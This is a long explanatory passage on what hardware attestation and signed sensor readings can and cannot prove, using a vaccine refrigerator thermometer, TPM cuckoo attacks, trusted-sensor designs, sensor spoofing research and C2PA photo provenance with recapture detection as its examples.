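# Can hardware attestation show that a measurement is genuine, or only that it is unaltered?

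## What does a hardware attestation say?

In hardware attestation, a device makes a signed statement about its own hardware, code or state, which a remote party can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of its use. A bank's server can refuse to deal with a machine whose software it does not recognise, and a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside its devices can withhold the model's key until a device has shown that it runs the right protected code. The document, known to engineers as RFC 9334, supplies the field's common vocabulary. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards.

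In these cases the question is about the device itself. People also ask about the world around a device, such as whether a thermometer really hung in the cold store, whether a photograph shows a real event, or whether an AI developer's chips did the work that the developer declared. Here the verifier (the party that checks) cares little about the device for its own sake, and the prover (the party being checked) often owns it. Someone can then draw a wrong conclusion from a flawless attestation.

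### The parts

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who has a program's hash can therefore use it later to check whether a copy of the program is identical to the original.

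A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key signs a message *m* by computing a value *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone computed *s* from exactly that *m* with the matching private key. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since. It does not show that the message was true when it was signed.

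A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking party picks for each new request and sends with it. The device has to include the nonce in what it signs, so a copy of an old answer would contain the wrong number.

The root of trust is the key and minimal hardware on which everything else in an attestation depends. Birkholz and colleagues define it as the component that somebody has to vouch for because the device produces no evidence about it. This is usually the manufacturer, which arranges for the chip to hold a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.

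A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's operator. The operating system and the administrator cannot read or change the code that runs there, and the TEE can attest to which code is running. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in many ordinary computers, does less. It holds a private key and a few protected registers, and signs their contents on request.

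### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a clinic's server requests patient records from a hospital, which sends records only to machines in a known good state. In RFC 9334's terms, the clinic's server is the attester, the hospital's records system is the relying party, and a service the hospital trusts to examine such machines is the verifier.

1. The endorser, here the maker of the server's security chip, gives the verifier a certificate for the chip's public key. The publisher of the software supplies reference values: the hashes of the versions it regards as good.
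2. The server starts. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system), stores the hash where the bootloader cannot change it, and only then hands over control. The bootloader does the same to the core of the operating system. In a TPM, software cannot overwrite the register that holds these hashes. It can only extend it: new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value thus depends on every program in the sequence and on their order.
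3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The chip signs the nonce together with the register values. The signed bundle is the evidence.
5. The verifier tests the signature against the certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the register values against the reference values. It then signs a verdict of its own, the attestation result.
6. The hospital's system applies its own rule to the verdict and sends the records, or doesn't.

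When one body both appraises the evidence and acts on it, as an inspectorate would, it is both the verifier and the relying party, and we call it the "verifier".

Step 4 shows less than it may seem to, because the TPM does not inspect anything itself. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it depends on another component to feed it values, so trust has to cover both the chip and whatever feeds it. The nonce has a similar limit, because it shows that the signature is recent but not that the values are. A device may collect values when it boots, keep them until it has a network connection, and then sign them with a new nonce. RFC 9334 makes the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still fresh when it signs them, which is reasonable if the signer is honest but a rather weak safeguard if the signer belongs to the prover.

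The architecture also doesn't limit what goes into the bundle. Evidence may include configuration data, hashes, telemetry or even inferences, and the same signature covers them all. Some commercial systems already depend on this, including FIDO, a set of protocols for logging in by fingerprint or PIN. The user's device checks the fingerprint, and the website never sees it, but the website can get an attestation that the device is of a trustworthy type. Whether the website can then conclude that the right person touched the sensor depends on how well the device tells fingers apart.

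### Two meanings of "measurement"

Specialists in trusted computing call the hashes in step 2 "measurements". A clearer name for a hash of software or configuration is "code measurement". A value from a sensor, meter or counter is better called a "reading".

Metrologists, who study measurement in the ordinary sense, use the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. Its third edition (JCGM, 2012) defines measurement as the "process of experimentally obtaining" one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. This requires a description of the quantity that suits the use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that works under specified conditions. The vocabulary calls the quantity that one intends to measure the measurand. In one of its examples, a steel rod has a different length at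 23 °C than at 20 °C. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C, even a perfect reading taken in a room at 23 °C needs a correction.

By these definitions, a code measurement is not a measurement. JCGM excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the sequence of amino acids in a polypeptide. A program's identity looks like the same sort of property. One hash isn't meaningfully larger than another; it either matches the reference value or doesn't. That is why step 5 can give a definite result, and why a code measurement has no margin of error. A reading always has a margin of error, which a signature does not narrow.

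Trueness, in the same vocabulary, is the "closeness of agreement" between the average of an infinite number of repeated measured values and a reference value. Systematic error reduces it, but random scatter does not. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low has poor trueness, even though ten thousand signed readings from it will agree closely with one another.

The usual defence against such errors is traceability. The vocabulary's online entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, defines it as the property of a result that allows one to relate it to a reference "through a documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. For example, a technician compares the refrigerator's thermometer with a laboratory's, which someone has compared with a national standard, and so on. The entry cautions that traceability does not guarantee that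 nobody made a mistake. It also notes that people use "traceability" for the history of an item or a document, so the committee prefers the full term, "metrological traceability", where the two meanings might be confused. A log of signed records has traceability in the documentary sense. One can trace every entry to a key without learning when anyone last calibrated the probe.

(A fourth edition is on its way. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision to put its final draft to a vote of the member organisations.)

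### From the refrigerator to the conclusion

Mari and Petri, in *Measurement*, describe measurement as a bridge from the empirical world to the information world. A signature applies only once the measurement has become information. In a clinic's vaccine refrigerator, for example, heat passes between the contents and a thermometer's probe, and a circuit turns the state of the probe into a number. Firmware puts the number in a record with a time and a place, then signs the record. The record goes to a health inspector, who concludes that the doses are fit for use.

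| Link | In the refrigerator | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity to sensor | The temperature of the store acts on the probe | No |
| Sensor to digital value | The state of the probe becomes "4.0 °C" | No. A code measurement can identify the conversion program, but not the condition of the probe or its wiring |
| Digital value to signed record | Firmware adds time and place, then signs | Only indirectly, through an attestation of the firmware |
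| Signed record to received record | The record travels to the inspector | Yes |
| Received record to inference | "These doses are fit for use" | No |

One of the five links is fully covered, and firmware attestation covers part of another. Trusted sensors, which sign data close to the sensing element, shorten the path data travels before it is signed but don't eliminate it.

Data are *unaltered* if they are the same bits that the device signed. A reading is *genuine* if the stated quantity caused it, at the stated place and time and under the stated conditions. Whether a reading is genuine therefore depends on what happened before the device signed it. A genuine reading is *conclusive* if it lets the inspector rule out every relevant explanation except the one claimed.

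Suppose the inspector receives a record that reads "4.0 °C, refrigerator B, Monday 09:00". The signature is valid, the nonce is right, and the firmware matches its reference value. The clinic claims that the doses in refrigerator B have stayed between 2 and 8 °C, the usual range for vaccines, since Friday evening. All of the following situations are consistent with the record and these checks.

| State of the world | Unaltered? | Genuine? | Conclusive for the clinic's claim? |
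|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator has held 4 °C since Friday | Yes | Yes | No |
| The power failed on Saturday, the store warmed to 15 °C and had cooled again by Monday | Yes | Yes | No |
| The thermometer hangs in refrigerator A | Yes | No, wrong place | No |
| The device stored the value on Friday and signed it on Monday under Monday's time | Yes | No, wrong time | No |
| The probe has drifted out of calibration and the store is at 9 °C | Yes | No, wrong conditions | No |
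| Someone with a copy of the key changed 11.0 to 4.0 on the way and signed again | No | No | No |

The first row may look like a slip, since in that state the clinic is telling the truth. But whether a reading is conclusive depends on what else could have produced it, and a weekend with a power cut produces the same record as a weekend without one. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Write R for the record, S for a steady weekend and O for an outage with recovery:

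P(S | R) / P(O | R) = [P(S) / P(O)] × [P(R | S) / P(R | O)]

A reading of 4 °C on Monday morning is about equally likely under both stories, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the record barely changes the inspector's odds between them. A better signature could not change those odds, but hourly readings since Friday could if they were genuine, because an unbroken run of 4 °C readings would be very unlikely if there had been an outage. If the clinic had claimed only that the air at the probe was 4 °C at nine on Monday, a genuine reading would have settled the claim, within the instrument's uncertainty.

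The reading from the drifted probe is harder to classify. The store's temperature did cause it, so one could call it genuine but inaccurate. The answer depends on what is recorded with the number. If the record lists the probe as calibrated, as a vaccine log normally would, that description is no longer true, and the reading is not genuine. Without such a description, the reading is genuine but its trueness is poor, and the inspector would be unwise to rely much on it.

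The same applies to where the doses stand. Suppose the doses on the door shelf are warm. If the record states the air temperature at the probe, the reading is genuine but inconclusive about the doses. If it states the temperature of the doses, the reading is not genuine. The measurand therefore has to be described, as metrologists insist, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reading or the inference from it was wrong.

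The last row is the only one where a measurement has been altered but still carries a valid signature, which requires the root of trust to fail. In the other five rows, the cryptography works as intended.

### Which device answered?

Even within trusted computing, where no sensor is involved, an attestation can come from the wrong machine. Parno pointed out in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) that the certificate a manufacturer issues with a TPM guarantees that the key belongs to some TPM, but doesn't establish which one. A user who asks a computer for an attestation can therefore get one with a real certificate, the right nonce and acceptable code measurements from a TPM in another machine that an adversary controls. Parno called this a cuckoo attack. The adversary's physical control matters because the TPM's designers, to save money, protected it only against software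 attacks, so its guarantees no longer hold once an adversary has the chip.

He put the problem into predicate logic. A user, Alice, vouches for the physical security of her computer, C. Three of the rules are unremarkable: a TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, a TPM in an insecure one is not, and a computer is exactly as trustworthy as the TPM inside it. Another rule, which reflects practice at the time, is that if a computer reports that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is there. Suppose C is infected and reports the TPM in the adversary's machine, M, as its own. By the last rule, that TPM is in C. Alice has vouched for C's physical security, so the TPM and C are both trustworthy. But the TPM is in M, which is not physically secure, so the TPM is untrustworthy, and so is C. The rules therefore imply both that Alice should trust her computer and that she should not.

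Parno blamed the last rule, which treats a computer's own report as proof of which chip it contains. Disconnecting the computer from the network does not fix the logic, because none of the rules involves a network. Timing the answer to check that it came from nearby would not have worked with the hardware of 2008, because a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature.

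Separate evidence linking a key to a particular computer would help. Parno considered a dedicated port wired directly to the TPM, and a hash of the computer's identity printed on its case for the user to photograph. The port would have required the whole industry to agree on a new connector, and users can trust a label on a public terminal only as far as they can be sure nobody has replaced it. He found none of the options that were feasible at the time fully satisfactory.

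The user was wrong about identity, meaning which particular object, in which place, held the key. The message's integrity was intact, since no bit changed between signature and receipt, and the code measurements correctly described the machine that produced them. Birkholz and colleagues also treat identity as a separate requirement. They ask for evidence bound to the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off claims from a more trustworthy machine. They also note that a company that wants only its own laptops on its network cannot rely on a policy that accepts every healthy laptop of the same make. They suggest that the verifier store the keys of individual devices, or that the owner run an endorser that vouches only for devices it owns.

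A register of public keys can identify a device but can't show where it is. If the health inspector has registered a key for the thermometer in refrigerator B, the inspector can reject a valid attestation from the thermometer next door. But if someone moves the registered thermometer next door, its key will still verify, and the inspector will need a seal on the bracket or a visit to the clinic to find out that it has moved. AI chips in a data centre need a similar check on their location.

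## What does a sensor's signature leave out?

Even if the health inspector knows which thermometer signed a record and where it hangs, someone could have changed the number before the device signed it. On a phone or small embedded computer, a reading passes through wiring, drivers, memory and often an application before it is signed, and the device's owner controls most of these. Since about 2010, engineers have tried to protect readings earlier on this path.

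### Moving the signature towards the sensor

*I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2010) proposes two designs for phones whose users have a reason to lie, for instance about where they are. The first needs no hardware beyond a TPM. A virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the phone's own operating system) takes the readings and signs them, and the TPM attests to the software. The second design builds TPM functions into each sensor. According to Saroiu and Wolman's patent, *Trusted sensors* (2014), the sensor signs each reading together with the value of a secure counter, and a remote service records which sensors belong to which device. If the counter goes up with every reading, a recipient who keeps track of its values can tell when an old reading is sent again.

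The virtual machine protects readings from a user who edits them in an application or in the phone's operating system. This works only if the isolating software has no exploitable flaw and the data arrives intact from the sensor. The signing sensor is more secure because it works whatever software the phone runs, but every sensor needs its own key and extra circuitry. This design also assumes that nobody can extract the key or tamper with the sensing element.

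A correctly signed number can still mislead a recipient who doesn't know the sensor's settings. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), give the example of GPS receivers with a "simulated mode", in which the receiver reports false locations. They propose a sensor attestation, in which the signature covers both the reading and the settings at the time. The verifier also requests an attestation of the software that produced them, and can then check some of the conditions under which the sensor took the reading. For a camera, the settings include flash, focus and exposure. For a Wi-Fi radio that works out its position from nearby base stations, they include the channels it listened on and for how long.

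Liu and colleagues built the system only for GPS, on a laptop processor and a phone processor. To protect users' privacy, they also included a layer that adds random noise to the coordinates before the device signs them. They still regard the result as trustworthy because it carries an attestation. That is reasonable if the recipient knows about the noise, but the device can correctly attest to a position that is inaccurate by design, because the attestation establishes only that a known procedure produced the number.

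Liu and colleagues' example application, TrustedDrive, opens a storage partition only when the GPS shows that an employee is on the company's premises, so a false position there would unlock the data. The attacks they consider do not include physical tampering with the TPM or manipulation of a sensor's surroundings, such as holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor.

Dua, Bulusu and colleagues (2014), in *Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems*, moved the sensors out of the phone and into a small device with a TPM, which they called a trusted sensing peripheral. The phone then only has to forward signed readings. They projected a battery life of over 80 days for a device that signs and sends a temperature every 30 seconds. The phone can also combine readings to save energy, and a separate protocol lets the recipient spot-check the results.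 By checking a fifth of the results, the recipient could detect a phone that was falsifying them within the first six false results.

Dua and colleagues began by asking how anyone can trust that data from other people's sensors truly represent the world. The peripheral solves only part of this problem. They acknowledge that drivers could agree to go slowly so that a navigation service registers a traffic jam. The GPS readings would be genuine, because the cars really did move slowly, but they would not be conclusive evidence of congestion. The researchers leave this threat open, arguing that it becomes much less likely when cheats have to change the physical world instead of a few lines of code.

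This seems right for a traffic service, where few people would go to such trouble over one street. It is less convincing where one party owns every sensor and has a lot to gain. The same goes for their assumption that the TPM is tamper-proof. In one case they cite, extracting the private key from an obsolete TPM took specialised skills, about six months and roughly $200,000 of equipment. A government or a large company could easily afford that, though a commuter won't do it.

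More recent work focuses on the hardware through which readings enter a processor. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, an architecture designed to keep readings secret on very simple devices, such as motion sensors and thermostats, even if all their software is malicious. A hardware monitor blocks access to the pins through which external circuits feed the processor. A trusted controller can authorise one particular program to read them once. If anything interrupts that program, the chip resets and erases the data.

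They verified the monitor with a model checker, which checks every state a digital design can enter, and then proved that the verified properties together ensure the secrecy they wanted. By "birth" they mean the moment when a physical quantity has been digitized and software can access it. The proof therefore covers who may read the number but not the voltage it came from.

Noori and Shepherd (2026), in *SensorGuard-RV*, removed the driver software from the protected path as well. When their device starts, trusted firmware configures an accelerometer and then operates a switch that only a reset can undo. After that, a fixed circuit has sole access to the accelerometer. It encrypts each sample and adds an authentication tag, using a key that no software can read. A special processor instruction releases the sample only if the tag is valid and the sequence number is higher than the last one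 accepted. Ordinary software carries the encrypted packet from one end to the other, but can't forge it. (All this happens inside one device. To convince a distant verifier, the device would still need to attest to the program that uses the sample.)

The protection adds little delay. Encryption and decryption take 30 of the 5,191 clock cycles a sample needs to arrive, although the estimated power of the whole system triples, from 118 to 368 milliwatts. In a run of 10,000 samples, none failed authentication. The path can carry 19,015 samples a second, but the accelerometer, as configured, makes only 100 new measurements a second. At full speed, about 190 packets in a row can contain the same measurement, each with a new sequence number and a valid tag. The sequence gives the order in which the circuit acquired the samples, not their age, as Noori and Shepherd point out, and a nonce doesn't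 show their age either.

| Design | Where protection starts | What comes before it |
|---|---|---|
| Saroiu and Wolman, virtual machine | In isolated software | The sensor, its settings and its link to the processor |
| Saroiu and Wolman, signing sensor | Inside the sensor unit | The sensing element and its analog circuit |
| Liu and colleagues | In isolated software that also records the settings | The sensor and its link to the processor |
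| Dua and colleagues | In a separate device built around the sensors | The sensors and their links inside that device |
| De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues | Where the processor receives the digital value | The external circuit, including the sensor |
| Noori and Shepherd | In a fixed circuit that reads the sensor | The accelerometer, its link on the circuit board and its initial configuration |

One of the 2010 designs already put the key inside the sensor, so the point where protection starts has not moved steadily forward since then. Much of the later work protects a slightly longer path with more ordinary parts, or adds something the signing sensor lacked, such as a record of settings or a formal proof. In all of these designs, protection starts after the transducer, the component that turns a physical influence into an electrical signal.

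### Why the transducer is the limit

There are no data to sign before the transducer, only the air in the refrigerator. Placing a key directly behind the transducer still doesn't close the gap for practical purposes, because a transducer usually responds to a proxy for the quantity people care about, and other causes can produce the same response.

*SoK* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020), a review of attacks on sensors and defences against them, mentions the adulteration of milk with melamine. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen. Melamine is rich in nitrogen but isn't protein, so adding it raised the estimate. Buyers could overestimate the milk's protein even when the instruments measured its nitrogen accurately.

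Inside a sensor, there are several more proxies. A thermometer's probe may produce a small voltage, which an amplifier enlarges and a converter turns into a number. Yan and colleagues describe a sensor as a chain of *m* components, each with a transfer function that relates its output to its input. Component *i* receives a legitimate signal x_i and some noise n_i, and produces

x_(i+1) = f_i(x_i, n_i)

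Each output is the next component's input, so the final reading *y* is

y = f_m(… f_2(f_1(x_1, n_1), n_2) …, n_m) = f(x_1, n)

where x_1 is the physical stimulus at the transducer and n is the list of all the noise terms. Engineers have long used this description. Yan and colleagues add deliberate interference to it. If a physical signal a_i, such as a sound or a radio wave, reaches component *i*, the component may convert it into an electrical disturbance a′_i = h_i(a_i). The reading becomes

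y = f(x_1, n + a′)

Ordinary sensor models rarely include the function h_i, because nobody intended the component to receive such signals. For example, a wire between a probe and an amplifier can also act as an antenna.

Suppose that the refrigerator's thermometer has a probe that gives 10 millivolts per degree Celsius, an amplifier that multiplies this by ten, and a converter that counts every 100 millivolts as one degree. Leave out ordinary noise, and let a disturbance of a′ millivolts enter at the amplifier's input. Then

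y = 10 × (10·x_1 + a′) / 100 = x_1 + a′/10

If the store is at 4 °C and there is no disturbance, the thermometer reads 4.0. It also reads 4.0 if the store is at 9 °C and the disturbance is −50 millivolts. The equation has two unknowns, and the signed record gives only *y*. The converter receives 400 millivolts in both cases, so everything after the amplifier, including the part that signs, behaves the same way, and moving the key closer to the converter makes no difference.

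Researchers have shown such effects on many real sensors. In the experiments that Yan and colleagues review, sound affected gyroscopes and accelerometers, light affected cameras and lidars (which measure distance with lasers), and radio waves affected microphones. Some sensors stopped giving usable output. Others gave plausible false values. In one experiment, a stationary phone registered movement and so steered a toy car. Electromagnetic interference has also made software connected to a thermocouple, a common temperature sensor, display −1409 °F, which is below absolute zero. A simple range check would reject that value but not a plausible false reading such as 4 °C.

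Yan and colleagues exclude cases where someone changes the stimulus itself, for example by warming a thermocouple with a hairdryer. They note that the thermocouple still correctly measures the temperature around it. In the equation, x_1 has changed and a′ is zero. As with the doses on the door shelf, whether the reading is genuine depends on which temperature it is recorded as. Improving the sensor's circuitry cannot help, because the circuitry is working properly.

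They also assume that the attacker cannot touch the sensor and can only study similar ones. A clinic that wanted to deceive an inspector would have an advantage over such an attacker, because it owns the thermometer and can have months of unsupervised access to it. The defences in this literature mostly protect a sensor's owner against outsiders, so they may be weaker when the owner is the prover.

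### What the defences can detect

Yan and colleagues represent a detector as a function that returns 1 if there is an attack and 0 otherwise. Its inputs can include the signals at every stage of the sensor, plus noise and interference. A remote verifier normally receives only the final signal, *y*, so it cannot run most such detectors. To support them, the device would also have to sign some intermediate evidence, such as a warning that a component has overloaded or a summary of the frequencies present. Some sensors already keep such information for debugging but do not pass it to software.

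Shielding reduces interference before it enters the circuit. A metal enclosure around the thermometer's wiring would weaken radio signals, and padding can do the same for sound. But the inspector would not learn from a shield that someone had tried to interfere. The shield also has to leave the sensor open to what it measures. A lidar has to receive laser light, and the refrigerator's probe has to exchange heat with the air. Designers can at least narrow the opening by having the sensor receive signals only from certain directions, at certain times or at certain wavelengths.

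Filters remove signals outside the range of frequencies a sensor needs. Most miniature accelerometers, for example, should respond to movements below about 750 cycles per second, so a filter can discard much faster vibrations. Interference within the range passes through with the real signal. The cut-off is also gradual in practice, and Yan and colleagues report that the filters in many accelerometers let through enough of the higher frequencies to affect the output. A filter can also make detection harder, because the unwanted frequencies it removes may be the only trace of an attack.

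For that reason, some designs add a receiver to look for interference, such as a microphone beside a motion sensor that loud sound could disturb. This works for the kinds of interference the designer thought of. Sensors that emit a signal and wait for its reflection can also pause their signal at random. Anything that looks like a reflection during the pause must have come from somewhere else. The random pause serves much the same purpose as a nonce, and physical challenges against staged scenes extend the idea. Pausing at random makes an attack much harder, though Yan and colleagues say a more capable attacker may still get past it.

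A second sensor helps if the same cause is unlikely to disturb both. Let the store's temperature be *x*, and let two thermometers have errors e_A and e_B. Their readings differ by

y_A − y_B = (x + e_A) − (x + e_B) = e_A − e_B

Comparing two thermometers' readings cancels out the temperature, so it shows only whether their errors differ. Two electronic thermometers of the same make might respond to a radio signal with the same error, leaving no difference to notice, though an electronic thermometer and an alcohol thermometer almost certainly would not. However, both kinds would correctly register the cold from an ice pack placed beside them while the rest of the store grew warm. Adding thermometers beside the ice pack would not reveal that warming, just as a better lens does not help when a camera is pointed at a photograph on a screen.

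The comparison also needs a threshold, because even untampered thermometers rarely agree exactly. A threshold that is too tight excludes good data. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration once found that its algorithms had wrongly excluded data from a temperature sensor in Alaska as anomalous.

It also matters who controls the sensors. Dua and colleagues discuss an older scheme that accepts a report only if at least *t* + 1 nearby sensors agree on it, which works as long as an attacker controls no more than *t* of them. They also discuss systems that give a low reputation to any source whose readings stand out from its neighbours'. These systems are better at detecting faults than deliberate falsification, since a careful liar sends values that do not stand out. Such methods suit sensors that belong to many unrelated people. In the clinic, one party owns every thermometer,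 so five that agree may be little better than one, and adding a single thermometer owned by the inspector would help more.

Calibration tests the transfer function directly. A technician exposes the probe to a known temperature x_1, records *y*, and repeats this at several temperatures to estimate *f* and correct for its errors. This would expose the clinic's drifted probe. But the result holds only for the test conditions, which presumably include no interference. If calibrations in March and September agree, a slow drift in between is unlikely, but a disturbance that lasted one weekend in June remains possible. And if the clinic can handle the thermometer between the test and its use, the inspector needs some assurance that it is still the same instrument in the same state. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they test their equipment.

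Attestation can help with part of this. Many sensors store their calibration as a few numbers, and anyone who can change those numbers can shift every later reading. Noori and Shepherd list miscalibration among the risks of leaving a sensor's configuration open to software, and their switch prevents software from changing the accelerometer's configuration until the next reset. Using Liu and colleagues' approach, a thermometer could sign its calibration values along with each temperature, and the inspector could compare those values with the laboratory's certificate. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the calibration values, but even if they matched, the inspector would still need to test the probe, for example by hanging their own thermometer beside it for an hour.

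## Can a device tell that the scene before it has been staged?

A camera has the same limitation as a thermometer, because its signature can cover only what happens after light reaches the sensor. Signed photographs are the best-studied example of the problem because many people have reasons to fake pictures or to expose fakes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of over 300 organisations and individuals, publishes a standard for signing them.

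### What a signed photograph asserts

A camera that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each picture. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts. The assertions are statements about the picture, such as where the camera was or how someone edited the file. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and a digital signature covers the claim. Two assertions are required. One contains a hash of the picture, so any later change to the picture invalidates the manifest. The other lists what the signer did, such as creating or editing the file. C2PA adds in its implementation guidance that the creator of new content must state the content's source type, for example whether it came from a camera or a generative model.

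The signer takes responsibility for assertions it labels "created", but vouches less for any "gathered" assertions it passes on, which come from outside its trusted environment. In its security guidance, C2PA warns developers to distinguish the two clearly on screen.

A program that checks a picture can report that its manifest is well-formed, valid and trusted. The manifest is well-formed if the program can parse it, valid if the signature matches and nobody has revoked the certificate, and trusted if the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's list. None of these tests concerns the scene, and C2PA says that its credentials do not judge whether provenance data are "true". In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA defines authenticity as a property of facts that one can verify cryptographically "as not having been tampered with". Someone who sees "authentic" next to a news photograph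 will probably expect it to mean more than unaltered.

When an outside authority time-stamps a picture, it confirms that the picture and its manifest existed at that moment. The picture can't be newer than the time-stamp, but the event it shows may be much older. Someone who photographs a ten-year-old print today can get today's time-stamp.

### When the manifest itself is wrong

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for its Z6III camera with a signing service that it said would increase the credibility of images. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found that the camera could validly sign a picture that it had not captured in the way the manifest claimed. Nikon told the service's users in an email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, that it had confirmed "a technical issue" with the recording of provenance on 4 September and had suspended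 the service. It also revoked every certificate it had issued. The credentials on the affected pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

An attestation of the camera's firmware would not have helped, because the flawed firmware was Nikon's official release and would have matched its reference value.

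Revocation also affects legitimate images, because it applies to a certificate and not to individual pictures. C2PA gives the example of an organisation that signs 1,000 images a day with one key and takes seven days to discover a breach and replace the key. Revocation then removes valid credentials from 7,000 of the organisation's images along with the attacker's. Nikon's customers likewise lost the credentials on legitimate photographs taken while the service was running. Revocation didn't fully fix the problem, because the tools that check credentials also needed changes, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

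### Photographing a screen

A photograph can mislead people even if every assertion in its manifest is true. C2PA's security guidance describes someone photographing an image on a high-definition television. The result is "technically valid and realistic", but without context a viewer would take it for a picture of a real event. The manifest correctly records that this camera captured this light at this time and place. As with the doses on the refrigerator's door shelf, whether the reading is genuine depends on how it is described. If the television shows a riot, the photograph is a genuine record of the screen but not of the riot, and the caption will usually mention only the riot.

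In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025; not the Liu who designed attestations for GPS settings) call such pictures recaptures. They assume that the deceiver operates the camera, much as the clinic operates its thermometer. The deceiver can photograph anything shown on a flat screen or printed board, but cannot attack the camera's hardware or software, or change the signed picture without detection. A recapture is misleading if viewers can't see that there is a display, for instance because the television's frame is outside the picture. It is malicious only if someone made the displayed content to deceive. Their detection system, also called Scoop, looks for misleading recaptures and leaves viewers to judge whether they are malicious.

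People are poor at spotting recaptures. Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults eight original photographs and eight recaptures from high-quality televisions. The participants knew that some of the pictures were recaptures but classified only 50.15% correctly, which is about chance.

Scoop compares two sets of distances. Some phones have a time-of-flight sensor, which measures the distance to each part of the scene by sending out light and timing its return. The phone stores this depth map with the picture as part of its provenance data. Later, on the viewer's computer, a machine-learning model estimates depth from the picture alone. If a television two metres from the phone shows a street, the sensor finds a flat surface at two metres, while the model might place cars at five metres and houses at thirty.

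Disagreement between the two maps exposes a recapture. Flatness alone would prove little, since walls and floors are flat too. The maps disagree because recaptures fool depth models as easily as they fool people. When Liu and colleagues photographed a television with its frame visible, the models reported only a flat surface. When the frame was outside the picture, every model they tried reported the depth of the displayed scene.

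Simply subtracting one map from the other would not work. The sensor's map is coarse and noisy, and the model's estimates become unreliable when a scene contains several objects. Scoop therefore divides the measured map into continuous surfaces and checks each one:

1. It tests whether the same pixels also form a single surface in the estimated map.
2. If they don't, it accepts a near match, in which the largest piece covers, say, 90% of the surface.
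3. If that fails too, it tries to move one shape into alignment with the other.

If a surface fails all three tests, Scoop highlights it in red for the viewer.

To evaluate Scoop, Liu and colleagues built 122 test cases, by their count 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes. They used three large televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures, and recorded every case as a photograph and a ten-second video on two phones. They had tuned Scoop on separate data.

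| Phone | Recaptures flagged | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | 0.02% as printed, probably 2.2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro with a coarser depth map | 90.91% | 17.78% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.03% | 17.78% |

The printed 0.02% can't be right, because one error among 44 scenes would be 2.3%. The other percentages exactly match 73, 70 and 57 of 77 recaptures flagged correctly, and 8 of 45 ordinary scenes flagged wrongly. Most likely, the rate was one error in 45, or 0.022, and somebody forgot to convert it to a percentage. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 12%.

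Even a false-positive rate of 2.2% matters if recaptures are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 signed photographs are misleading recaptures. Scoop on the iPhone would flag about 95 of them, along with about 2,200 ordinary pictures, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. This is tolerable for a tool that helps people decide which pictures to examine more closely, as Liu and colleagues present it, but not for one that rejects pictures automatically.

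The Samsung phone did worse partly because its type of depth sensor works poorly with reflected light, and partly because the manufacturer had not calibrated that sensor against the main camera. Scoop is also slow, taking an average of 69 seconds to analyse one iPhone picture, although Liu and colleagues had not tried to optimise it.

Scoop cannot detect staging in some scenes. If someone displays a doctored contract on a screen, both maps show a flat surface, as they would for a real sheet of paper. A life-size three-dimensional model could match the depth that the picture implies. The phones' sensors also reach only about eight metres. Liu and colleagues excluded all these cases from their tests. A prover who knew how Scoop works could choose one of them, so the detection rates probably overstate how often Scoop would catch a careful prover.

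Many other recapture detectors look for the faint patterns that a particular type of screen leaves in a photograph, so they need retraining as screens change. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) produced signed fake photographs that got past both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) identifies limits in checks that pair the camera with an infrared sensor, and proposes estimating depth from the dual-pixel image sensors already in many phones. In its experiments, that method caught every recapture and rejected no genuine picture. Depth seems the more promising approach for flat displays. In *Scoop*, a later summary of their work, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2026) call for standard depth data within C2PA.

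### Changing the scene to test the reading

All these checks examine what the prover chooses to send. A verifier who can act on the scene can also change something in it unpredictably and see whether the readings change accordingly. Engineers call this physical challenge and response.

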